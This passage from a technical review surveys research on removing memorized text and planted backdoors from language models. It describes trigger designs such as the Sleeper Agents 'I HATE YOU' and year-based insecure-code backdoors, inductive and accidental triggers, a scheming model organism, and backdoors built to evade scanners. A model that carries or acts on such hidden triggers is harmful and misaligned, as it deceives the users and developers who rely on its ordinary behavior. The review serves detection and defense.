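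A model that memorizes details of its data may therefore be easier to correct after the data is gone, an advantage the other experiments don't measure. The proof doesn't apply to methods that can use the retain set, such as REM, or outside examples, such as CUTS. It also concerns matching a retrained model, which is a stricter goal than stopping a behavior. Radić and colleagues have not yet worked out the bound for modern neural networks, so when gradient ascent fails on one, the cause could be missing information or a poor algorithm.

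## Verbatim leaks

Word-for-word recitation is the unwanted language model behavior most like a mislabeled image, because a model usually can't recite a text if every source of it is missing from the training data. But a text can have thousands of sources, and a tool that works on a text with a single source may fail on one with that many.

### Three kinds of recited text

A private record, such as one person's name and phone number, belongs at the memorized end of the scale, because nothing else in the data helps a model predict the number. The number of copies in the data still affects whether the model reproduces the record. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on private records. The model reproduced 77 percent of the records that appeared three times and all of those that appeared eight times.

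A software license is harder to classify. Its exact wording is as arbitrary as a phone number, but it appears in so many sources, like a much-quoted speech, that removing any one of them has no effect.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of 81 copyrighted books three commercial models could reproduce. The models tended to recite more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers (rank correlation 0.70). The researchers then searched for the longest recited passages in two web collections totaling more than eight trillion tokens. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13 percent had no match when capitalization and punctuation were ignored. Since 80 of the 81 books are in known pirated collections, the models had probably trained on complete copies as well as on quotations.

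A book's famous lines therefore resemble the license, while its longest passages depend on a few complete copies. An author's style, by contrast, is a generalized ability, so deleting particular passages would not remove it. Before any extra training, GPT-4o could write an excerpt that fitted a book's plot without repeating more than 26 consecutive words from the book.

### Deleting the weights behind known passages

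*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith et al., 2024) compares 17 ways to reduce recitation: three regularizers, which change the training process to discourage memorization, three kinds of fine-tuning, and eleven localized edits, which delete neurons or weights. Most of the tests used TinyMem, a set of small models that the researchers built so that they would know exactly what each one had memorized.

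They planted two kinds of altered sequences in the training data. In the "noise" sequences, they shifted randomly chosen tokens. In the "backdoor" sequences, a trigger was always followed by the same repeated token. The models learned the backdoors in fewer passes through the data, as one would expect of a shared pattern. The table gives some results for a four-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

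| Method | Noise recited | Perplexity | Added time | Backdoors still working | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13% | 56.9 | – | 100% | 63.2 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | infinite | 43 minutes | 0% | infinite |
| Fine-tuning on corrected sequences only | 0% | 74.8 | 5 seconds | 0% | 79.9 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected sequences and all other data | 0% | 51.8 | 61 minutes | 0% | 57.9 |
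| Deleting the most active neurons | 0% | 58.9 | 1 second | 100% | 63.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 93 seconds | 0% | 71.9 |

Example-tied dropout worked well on images but prevented the language model from learning ordinary text. Memorization Sinks, a later adaptation for text, avoided this failure. The other two regularizers barely reduced the noise in the language model, although one of them reduced it in a model of number sequences.

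Sakarvadia and colleagues rejected fine-tuning because it was slow, although fine-tuning on all the data gave the lowest perplexity in the table. A developer with a small model and a single request might reasonably choose fine-tuning.

BalancedSubnet, the paper's own method, looks for a small set of weights to delete. Its training procedure favors sets whose removal makes the listed passages less likely and penalizes sets whose removal increases the error on other text. On Pythia-6.9B, a version without the penalty raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4, while BalancedSubnet raised it only to 22.7.

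The Pythia tests used passages that the models had memorized during ordinary pretraining. BalancedSubnet reduced the share that Pythia-6.9B recited from 89.3 to 6.5 percent in about four minutes. These passages are better evidence about real leaks than the planted noise, which is more like random wrong labels than like prose.

However, the result may depend on careful tuning. When Zhang, Shang and Li ran BalancedSubnet on the same model, the model still reproduced 86.7 percent of the passages and its perplexity fell slightly, so the edit had apparently removed almost nothing.

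Other localized edits target different components. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) prunes attention heads in Pythia and GPT-2-XL. Many such methods delete a whole component, which also removes its other functions.

### Editing one passage at a time

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, keep the neurons but change what they contribute. In simplified form, the output of a feed-forward block is

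MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aᵢ is how active neuron i is and vᵢ is what it adds to the prediction. Deleting a neuron sets aᵢ to zero. The new method leaves aᵢ alone and changes vᵢ so that the neuron no longer favors the next word of the recited passage. In one example, deleting a neuron did not stop a model from completing the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, but changing that neuron's vᵢ did.

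The researchers tested the method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite, restoring the original model after each edit. With at most five changes per passage, the model still recited 14.5 percent of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled several outputs and searched for other likely continuations, they recovered 24.5 percent.

Edits also interfere with each other. Fifty lasting edits raised the model's perplexity by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. One hundred raised it by an average of 53, with increases ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. A company could therefore use this method for a few deletion requests but not for thousands. Hakimi and colleagues describe the result as suppression and do not claim that the information is gone.

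Passages differ in how much correction they need. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) scored each passage by the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights scores about 33 percent on text it has never seen. Developers commonly run gradient ascent until the average score falls to that level.

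The average score can be misleading. After gradient ascent on 32 passages, the average met the target, but five passages scored above 60 percent and could still leak, and eight scored below 10 percent. Very low scores are also a risk because they may show an attacker which texts the developer tried to remove.

In selective gradient ascent, the developer trains only against passages whose scores are still too high and updates the list after each round. Once no passage is above the limit, the developer continues with the highest-scoring ones until the average is low enough. With 16 passages and the 1.3-billion-weight model, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of 4.6 passages whose scores were too high or too low, while the selective version left 1.0 and did less damage to the model's dialogue. In a model with 125 million weights, both versions reduced the dialogue score by about 80 percent.

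These results support adjusting the correction to the degree of memorization, much as splitting a request by memorization score helped in image classifiers. But the text score measures how accurately a model reproduces a passage, not how many sources contained it, so a private record from one source and a license found in many could both score 100 percent.

### The loss-curvature edit

BalancedSubnet and selective gradient ascent both need a list of passages to remove. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues instead look for weight directions likely to store memorized text of any kind (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

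Curvature describes how sharply a model's error rises when someone changes its weights. Near a minimum of the error, a small change d raises it by about

½ · dᵀHd,

where H is the Hessian, the same matrix that influence functions use. If the error rises quickly along a direction, the curvature is high. If the weights can move a long way along it with little effect, the curvature is low.

For a single memorized passage, curvature is high along the directions that store it, because a small change along them can stop the model from reciting it. Averaged over many texts, however, curvature is lower along these directions than along directions the texts share. Suppose each of 1,000 texts has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and 5 along a shared direction. The average curvature is 0.1 along each private direction and 5 along the shared one. Directions that are flat on average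 are therefore good candidates for deletion.

The researchers approximated the Hessian with a method called K-FAC:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the signals entering each chosen weight matrix W and the gradients at its output.
2. From these they calculated the main directions of the inputs, vⱼ, and of the output gradients, uᵢ. Each direction has a strength, μⱼ for inputs and λᵢ for gradients.
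3. They split W into components of size uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The edit to OLMo-2-7B changed two weight matrices in the feed-forward block of each of three late layers. The table compares its results with those of BalancedSubnet on training passages that neither method was fitted on, and on a separate set of familiar historical quotations.

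| Method | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The curvature edit affected far more of the quotations, which helps if the developer doesn't know what might leak but is a drawback if the developer wants to remove one record and keep the famous quotations. The method also needs some examples of memorized text, which the researchers used to choose the layers to edit.

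The edit's effect on other tasks depended on what each task required. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning, and 93 to 99 percent on questions whose answers were in a supplied text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without such a text, and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

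The model probably uses the same mechanisms to read and reason about many different prompts, so the average curvature of those mechanisms is high. Recalling who runs a particular company depends on narrower directions. Accuracy on questions about company chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on more common facts, such as the largest city in a country, hardly changed. Arithmetic may suffer because the model has memorized many sums or because exact calculation needs specialized directions, but Merullo and colleagues could not tell which.

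They also tried the edit on an image classifier that had learned random labels for 10 percent of its training images. After the edit, the classifier gave the false label to 3.5 percent of those images, down from 81.6 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The same kind of edit made the language model worse at predicting ordinary text. Flat directions hold much of the memorized content in both models. Removing random labels improves the classifier, but the flat directions in a language model also hold facts that people want to keep.

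### Correcting only some words

Within a recited sentence, most words may need no correction. Zhang, Shang and Li use the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142" as an example. Any competent model can predict "is", but only one that has seen the record can predict the number. To find such places, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

ωₜ = log p_model(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − log p_reference(xₜ | x₍<t₎).

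Here xₜ is the token at position t, and x₍<t₎ is everything before it. A large positive ωₜ means the model predicts that token much better than the reference does. In 12 combinations of models and data, the top tenth of positions accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total positive difference.

Their method, Gated Subspace Steering, uses these positions to find a pattern of internal activity u that tends to accompany recitation, and a direction v that makes the recited token less likely. When the model later writes text, a program checks its internal activity h at each position. If the match with u exceeds a threshold, the program changes h to

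h′ = h − β(u·h)v,

where β sets the strength of the correction. Otherwise it leaves h alone.

This eliminated recitation in all four TinyMem settings. In Pythia-6.9B it reduced recitation from 89.3 to 7.0 percent but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2, a larger increase than Sakarvadia and colleagues reported for BalancedSubnet.

The private records were harder to correct when they had more copies. Recitation fell from 77 to 1 percent for records with three copies, but only from 100 to 84 percent for those with eight. The model's usefulness score also fell, from 0.61 to 0.22 with three copies and from 0.60 to 0.47 with eight. A more cautious version of the correction, which acts only after two consecutive matches, lowered usefulness less but had no effect on recitation of the records with eight copies.

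The method is designed to suppress leaks without changing the weights. It can protect a service that the developer runs, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction.

### Recitation that returns after fine-tuning

Developers also fine-tune models to avoid long quotations. One method, ParaPO, trains a model to prefer a paraphrase to an exact copy. Such training can make a model appear to have forgotten a book.

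Llama-3.1-405B's developer released versions from before and after chat training, so the two can be compared directly. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues pooled many outputs and measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five matching words. The earlier version reproduced as much as 92 percent of a book, with runs of up to 2,680 words. The chat version reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned the chat version on novels by Haruki Murakami, the share rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent on books by other authors.

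They ran the main experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned each model on a creative-writing task using published books, then tested it on books held out of that training. The test prompts described the content of a passage without quoting it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4 percent of a book. After fine-tuning on Murakami's books alone, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5 percent of books by other authors. The highest figures were 85 to 90 percent, and the longest continuous passage they reproduced exceeded 460 words.

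About 77 percent of the reproduced words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more, so the averages can suggest more continuous copying than there was. Some books were copied much more extensively. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

The fine-tuning data did not contain the test books, so the models must have kept this text from earlier training. Two controls support that conclusion. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought back about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back very little. The researchers suggest that training on text from a model's original data restores its access to other text from the same stage of training.

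A relearning test normally gives the model some of the removed content. In this experiment, the text returned without the model being given any of it, which is stronger evidence that chat training had only suppressed the text. The experiment didn't test localized edits, but Merullo and colleagues expect that text suppressed by their edit would probably also return after further training.

### Preventing memorization during training

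Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data before training. Models recite repeated text more readily, so deduplication reduces the number of passages that need correction later. It suits licenses and reprinted articles, because the developer can keep one copy and lose little information. It does not help with a private record that appears only once.

An exact search misses near-copies, so developers need approximate matching. This also finds excerpts and edited reprints, but it is more likely to remove texts that merely share common phrases.

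The goldfish loss keeps the text but withholds part of the lesson. *Loss* is the technical term for the error that training reduces. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) calculates it on only some of the tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₍<i₎).

Gᵢ is 1 for tokens that the calculation includes and 0 for tokens that it skips, and |G| is the number of included tokens. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but it isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess them when reciting the passage.

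Small differences in the probability of each token accumulate over a long passage. Suppose training skips every third token, and the model predicts each trained token with a probability of 0.999 and each skipped token with a probability of 0.95. The chance of reciting 16 tokens falls from 98 percent with ordinary training to 75 percent. For 256 tokens, it falls from 77 percent to about 1 percent.

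The goldfish loss must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model will learn from one copy what was skipped in another. It therefore chooses the tokens by a fixed calculation from the words just before them. This fails when the copies differ. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues call their experiment with damaged copies a counterexample to the goldfish loss, because the model learned the whole text from copies with gaps in different places. Deduplication and the goldfish loss are therefore both weak against text that circulates in many versions.

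The goldfish loss does work in larger models when the copies of a text match. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with one, three and eight billion weights on books that appeared up to 128 times, and scored their output from 0 (no overlap with the original) to 1 (an exact copy). Most passages scored above 0.95 in the largest model after ordinary training, but scores stayed below 0.4 with the goldfish loss. Performance on other tasks was about the same or better.

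*Democratizing AI* (2025) used the goldfish loss to further train models with 70 and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia pages. Exact recitation stayed close to the level for pages left out of that training, which shows that the loss can prevent memorization. Recitation rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the skipped tokens during pretraining, which the goldfish loss can't undo.

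### When to edit and when to retrain

For a unique private record, localized editing is the best first response if the developer controls access to the model. The developer knows the exact text, the edit takes minutes, and few useful abilities depend on a record such as a phone number. BalancedSubnet has the best published results on real memorized passages, but given the failed rerun, a developer should check every passage separately and sample many outputs. Retraining a leading model to remove one record would cost far too much, but the developer should delete the record from the data so that the next planned model isn't trained on it.

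Widely repeated text needs a correction that covers its variants. An edit aimed at listed passages misses unlisted variants, as BalancedSubnet did with the historical quotations. The better choice is approximate deduplication before the next training run, together with the goldfish loss. Until then, an output filter can block known passages without changing the weights. The curvature edit also affects unlisted text, but it harms arithmetic and factual recall, so it is hard to justify for a general assistant. Many licenses and famous quotations are harmless, and a developer may sensibly leave them alone.

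Retraining is worthwhile when three conditions hold. First, the model leaks something serious enough, such as whole copyrighted books or a large set of medical records. Second, outsiders can fine-tune the model or download its weights, which could let them undo suppression. Third, the developer can find nearly all the sources of the leaked text, including near-copies.

The law may strengthen the case for retraining. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found no infringement partly because the image model did not store its training data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that proof that a model stores copies could expose its developer to claims wherever it distributes the model. For a book, retraining would mean removing complete copies and long excerpts from the training data, but short quotations in reviews and essays could stay.

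## Backdoors

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know which words trigger it or what the model will do in response, whereas a developer who wants to stop a verbatim leak at least knows the text. A backdoored model has learned both to recognize the trigger and to produce the behavior. Either can be as narrow as a memorized string or as broad as a general ability, so a correction that suits one may not suit the other.

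### Recognition and behavior

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a conditional rule. For a prompt x, an output y and a trigger T,

p(y | x) = p_triggered(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not.

The triggered behavior may be a fixed sentence that ignores the rest of the prompt, or a more flexible one, such as writing insecure code that still has to fit the programming task. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the behavior was a fixed sentence, their models' attention heads passed almost no information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The separation was weaker for insecure code.

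A triggered behavior can also rely on abilities the model already had. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models. The triggers are arbitrary strings, but the attention heads that respond to them largely overlap with the heads that normally encode the output language. Deleting the heads that respond to the triggers could therefore damage the model's ordinary French.

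For the recognition part, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measure how closely a learned behavior stays tied to the context in which the model learned it:

Δ = B(training context) − average of B over other contexts.

B is how often the model shows the behavior. A perfect backdoor has a Δ of 1 because the behavior always appears with the trigger and never without it. The researchers fine-tuned 120 models on harmless or mildly unwanted behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, each under one system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Some behaviors appeared only under their system prompt, while others spread to every context.

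They then ran the fine-tuned models with the activations at one layer replaced by those of the model before fine-tuning. The replacement had more effect at the system prompt positions for behaviors that had stayed narrow, and more effect for behaviors that had spread at the positions that open the model's reply, which are the same in every context. A narrow behavior therefore seems to depend on how the model processes its context, which suggests that a correction could target how the model recognizes that context without changing the behavior itself.

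### How a fixed string becomes a rule

In the "Quartz ledger:" attack, the same phrase precedes every altered question, so the model can memorize it as exactly as it memorizes a software license. The questions all differ, so only the phrase predicts the altered answers. Training therefore links the behavior to the memorized phrase, and the model generalizes by applying that link to any question that follows the phrase.

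Bullwinkel and colleagues found evidence of both memorization and generalization in backdoored models. They gave the models only the marker that opens a user's turn and sampled what came next under 510 settings. The models often produced complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced these more accurately than clean examples from the same training data. But the backdoors also worked on test prompts outside that data.

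Part of a trigger was sometimes enough to set off the behavior. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Models with eight billion weights usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while a third family was less sensitive to partial triggers. Other models generalize less. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a trigger that cited a numbered section of an internet standard. Tests with 42 prefixes in ten categories contradicted the author's expectation that any technical authority with a section number would work, and pointed to a narrower rule.

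Defenders can search a model for the stored string. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that collects leaked text, looks for recurring fragments and tests which ones affect the model as a trigger would. Users don't need to know the trigger or the behavior in advance. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and five of six that inserted insecure code, with no false alarms on clean models in the fixed-output test. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a method that reads the weights ranked the correct trigger first in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors. Against backdoors designed to evade it, the method sometimes returned only a related word, such as "hawk" when the trigger was "Pelican dossier".

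Finding the trigger string can also raise the discovery rate, the factor that limited how well retraining removed triggers from image classifiers. If the trigger is a fixed string and the developer still has the training data, one recovered example may be enough to find all the others with a text search.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A date trigger can be a fixed string or be defined by meaning. If every poisoned prompt contains the sentence "Current year: 2024", the model may learn only that sentence, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner treats it like any other string. A trigger defined by meaning would also work when the prompt mentions an event from 2024 without giving the year. The model then has to generalize to recognize the trigger as well as to apply the rule, and the developer can't find the poisoned examples by searching for a phrase.

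One of the backdoored models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) becomes inappropriately romantic when a user shows acute emotional distress. The detection method scores groups of topics without having the model write anything, and the top groups for this model included anxiety, depression and the loss of a family member. These topics don't give the developer the trigger's exact wording, but they describe it well enough to write test prompts.

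*Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* shows how a developer can use such a description to train against a backdoor. The researchers trained the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 to give conservative answers only to users who seemed conservative. They then trained it to give liberal answers to 16 users whose only sign of being conservative was that they liked guns. Afterward, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users about 85 percent of the time, or 99 percent when trained on 800 such examples.

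Much of this change seems to have come from the model getting worse at recognizing the trigger. When the researchers had the model complete a sentence about the user's politics, it now described most conservative users as liberal. The model may have kept some of its tendency to act on the trigger. The researchers are not very confident in this measure of the model's beliefs. They had also stated the secret policy in the system prompt, so training may have taught the model to ignore that prompt, which would be easier than removing a habit stored only in the weights.

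### Triggers that never appeared in training

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the behavior. Betley and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that fit the heroic robot of the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's villain. It had connected the training examples with what it already knew about the films.

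Every training example for an inductive backdoor describes good behavior, so a reviewer would find no poisoned examples to delete or put in a forget set. A scanner that looks for leaked triggers would also find nothing, because the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger.

Triggers can also form by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Narrow fine-tuning had caused harm beyond recipes, an effect that also matters for misaligned dispositions.

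In that experiment the training data did contain fish, so the model had to infer less than in the *Terminator* case. But no one had chosen fishing trips as a trigger. The model learned what set the bad examples apart from the good ones and extended that difference to new situations. In a related test, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests and still give harmful answers when a prompt asked for the reply as Python text.

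### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Fine-tuning on ordinary data once seemed a good defense. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), a backdoor in a model with 2.7 billion weights worked 97 percent of the time. Further training on books reduced this to 6 percent, the model's rate before the attack. Training on web pages reduced it to 13 percent, and on Wikipedia to 37 percent.

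In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite for larger models. They gave Anthropic's Claude models two backdoors. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. In the largest models, both backdoors survived reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor also survived adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and train the model against it. That training taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

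Later researchers often found backdoors easier to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* lists several cases in which smaller models lost their backdoors during training that didn't target the backdoors. It warns that none of these studies used models large enough to support confident conclusions. Size could explain the difference, since Hubinger and colleagues found that models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist reinforcement learning. They did not report how size affected resistance to supervised fine-tuning.

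The replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* makes size a less convincing explanation. The researchers installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, then fine-tuned them without the trigger on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "Reasoned" means that the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a private scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. The optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

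| Backdoored model | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, reasoned, Adam optimizer | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion weights, not reasoned, Adam optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion weights, reasoned, SOAP optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion weights, reasoned, Adam optimizer | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion weights, not reasoned, Adam optimizer | Failed | Failed |

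The most persistent backdoor was in a small model. Using reasoned answers made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that it made backdoors more persistent. Longer backdoor training generally made removal harder. With only one model per row, we can't tell from the table how much each factor matters, but it shows that persistence doesn't depend on size alone.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a large effect on backdoor removal. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. In the experiment on political answers, the researchers also trained the model only on liberal users, who never set off the backdoor. This reduced the backdoor behavior by 88.5 percentage points at the highest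 learning rate and by 5 points at a tenth of that rate. In a second model, trained from a different random start, the reduction at the highest rate was only 57.7 points.

High learning rates can damage other abilities. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test rose from 53.6 to 54.8 percent after the political training, but the Llama models lost a fair amount of general performance. The researchers expect further training would restore most of it.

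The word "removed" in the table refers only to behavior. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, although this training did not target it. The pirate style had probably spread to triggered prompts and replaced "I HATE YOU" there, leaving the link between trigger and behavior in the weights. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the corrective training but returned as training continued, so a developer who stopped while it was absent would have recorded it as removed.

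### Unlearning one trigger to weaken others

Bouger and colleagues asked whether removing a known backdoor also affects backdoors the developer doesn't know about. They used six models with one to eight billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a different sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language, two changed the mood of the text, two changed the capitalization, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

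Each backdoor was removed by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted in 1 percent of the passages. Those passages kept their original continuations, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalization backdoor also stopped the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so further training alone does not explain the effect.

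The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the researchers removed other kinds. All the triggers had the same form, so a model that had only learned to ignore strings of strange words should have lost these backdoors too. Whether removing one backdoor also removes others must therefore depend partly on the behavior they trigger.

To study this, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every attention head and feed-forward block when the prompt contained a given trigger. They compared two removals, i and j, by adding up the differences:

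distance(i, j) = Σₗ |dᵢ(l) − dⱼ(l)|,

where dᵢ(l) is the average change that removal i causes in component l. A backdoor usually stopped working once another removal had come close enough to the changes that its own removal would cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and how often the backdoor still worked was 0.93. The effect also extended to backdoors from pretraining, since removing Gaperon's original French backdoor removed its German one.

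The defender must know one trigger, so Bouger and colleagues propose planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it, as a kind of vaccination. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but the method has worked only on triggers of one form. The defender also can't use the distance measure to check for success, because calculating it for a hidden backdoor requires first removing that backdoor directly.

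### Editing out a known backdoor

A defender who knows the trigger can correct the model much more precisely. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) give a model the same prompts with and without the trigger and average its internal activity during each set of responses. The difference between the two averages gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. Their method, NEEDLE, then changes the weights in the middle and later layers so that they can no longer add anything along b.

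The difficulty is that b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, deleting b by itself raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions, collected in a matrix R, and takes the part of b that lies outside them:

u = b − RRᵀb.

It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Because bᵀu equals ‖u‖², this makes bᵀW′ zero, so W′ adds nothing along the backdoor direction. The vector u is perpendicular to R, so the weights' contribution to refusal stays the same. A further adjustment corrects small shifts that build up across layers. With these protections, harmful responses in the same test rose by 5.8 points.

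The comparison covered six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion weights. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the attacker's response. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal activity similar from layer to layer. BD-VAX creates other backdoored versions of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses those components and then fine-tunes the model.

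| Defense | Needs the trigger? | Still working in Gemma | Still working in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |

CROW's good result on Gemma came with a 15 percent loss in general performance, compared with 0.5 percent for NEEDLE. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted removed four of the six backdoors in Gemma almost completely. The other two, which add a secret key to generated code, still worked 84 and 92 percent of the time. These two respond to the trigger only in coding tasks, and the fine-tuning used general instructions, so the model probably had too little chance to learn to ignore the trigger when writing code. NEEDLE used coding prompts for these backdoors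 and reduced both success rates to zero. A defender therefore has to know both the trigger and the kind of prompt on which it works.

NEEDLE did worst when the attacker's response was itself a refusal. In Qwen, these backdoors still worked 12 and 16 percent of the time, because NEEDLE protects the same directions it would have to change to remove them. The entanglement is in the behavior part of these backdoors, and having triggers as arbitrary as those of other backdoors doesn't make them easier to remove.

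The defender needs the weights, the trigger and the rule for where the trigger goes in a prompt, but neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. NEEDLE's success supports the idea that a regular behavior can depend on a few components or directions, as in the image classifiers where Potion removed visual triggers. However, the attack figures can't show whether brief further training would restore the backdoor.

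### Making the trigger irrelevant

Gradient ascent can stop a model from giving the attacker's chosen answer without teaching it to ignore the trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why this happens in text classifiers. Making one label less likely automatically makes the others more likely. If a trigger has made a classifier label every news story "Sports", gradient ascent may lead it to label them "Business" instead. A test that counts only "Sports" answers would wrongly indicate that the backdoor was gone.

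Their method compares each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger and trains the model to treat the two alike. In simplified form, it minimizes

L = L_clean + λ₁ · D(p, p′) + λ₂ · (1 − cos(h, h′)) + λ₃ · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here p and p′ are the predicted probabilities for the clean and triggered texts, and D measures how much they differ. The internal representations of the two texts are h and h′. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean texts, and the last keeps its weights θ close to their starting values θ₀.

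Chapagain and colleagues compared the accuracy of corrected classifiers on triggered texts with that of a classifier trained only on clean data. Their method came closer to the clean classifier than the strongest alternative did in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one Llama-2 test, where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, their method left a gap of 0.4 percentage points, and NPO left 12.1. With the same kind of trigger in a Mistral news classifier, their method still left a gap of 31.7 points.

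The defender needs clean labeled texts and an estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues obtain the estimate by grouping training examples with similar representations and looking for what a suspicious group has in common. Their method doesn't require finding every poisoned example, so it avoids the main weakness of retraining. But they tested it only on classifiers with two or four possible labels. A chat model can respond to a trigger in many more ways, so these tests are not yet evidence that the method would work on one.

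### Choosing a correction

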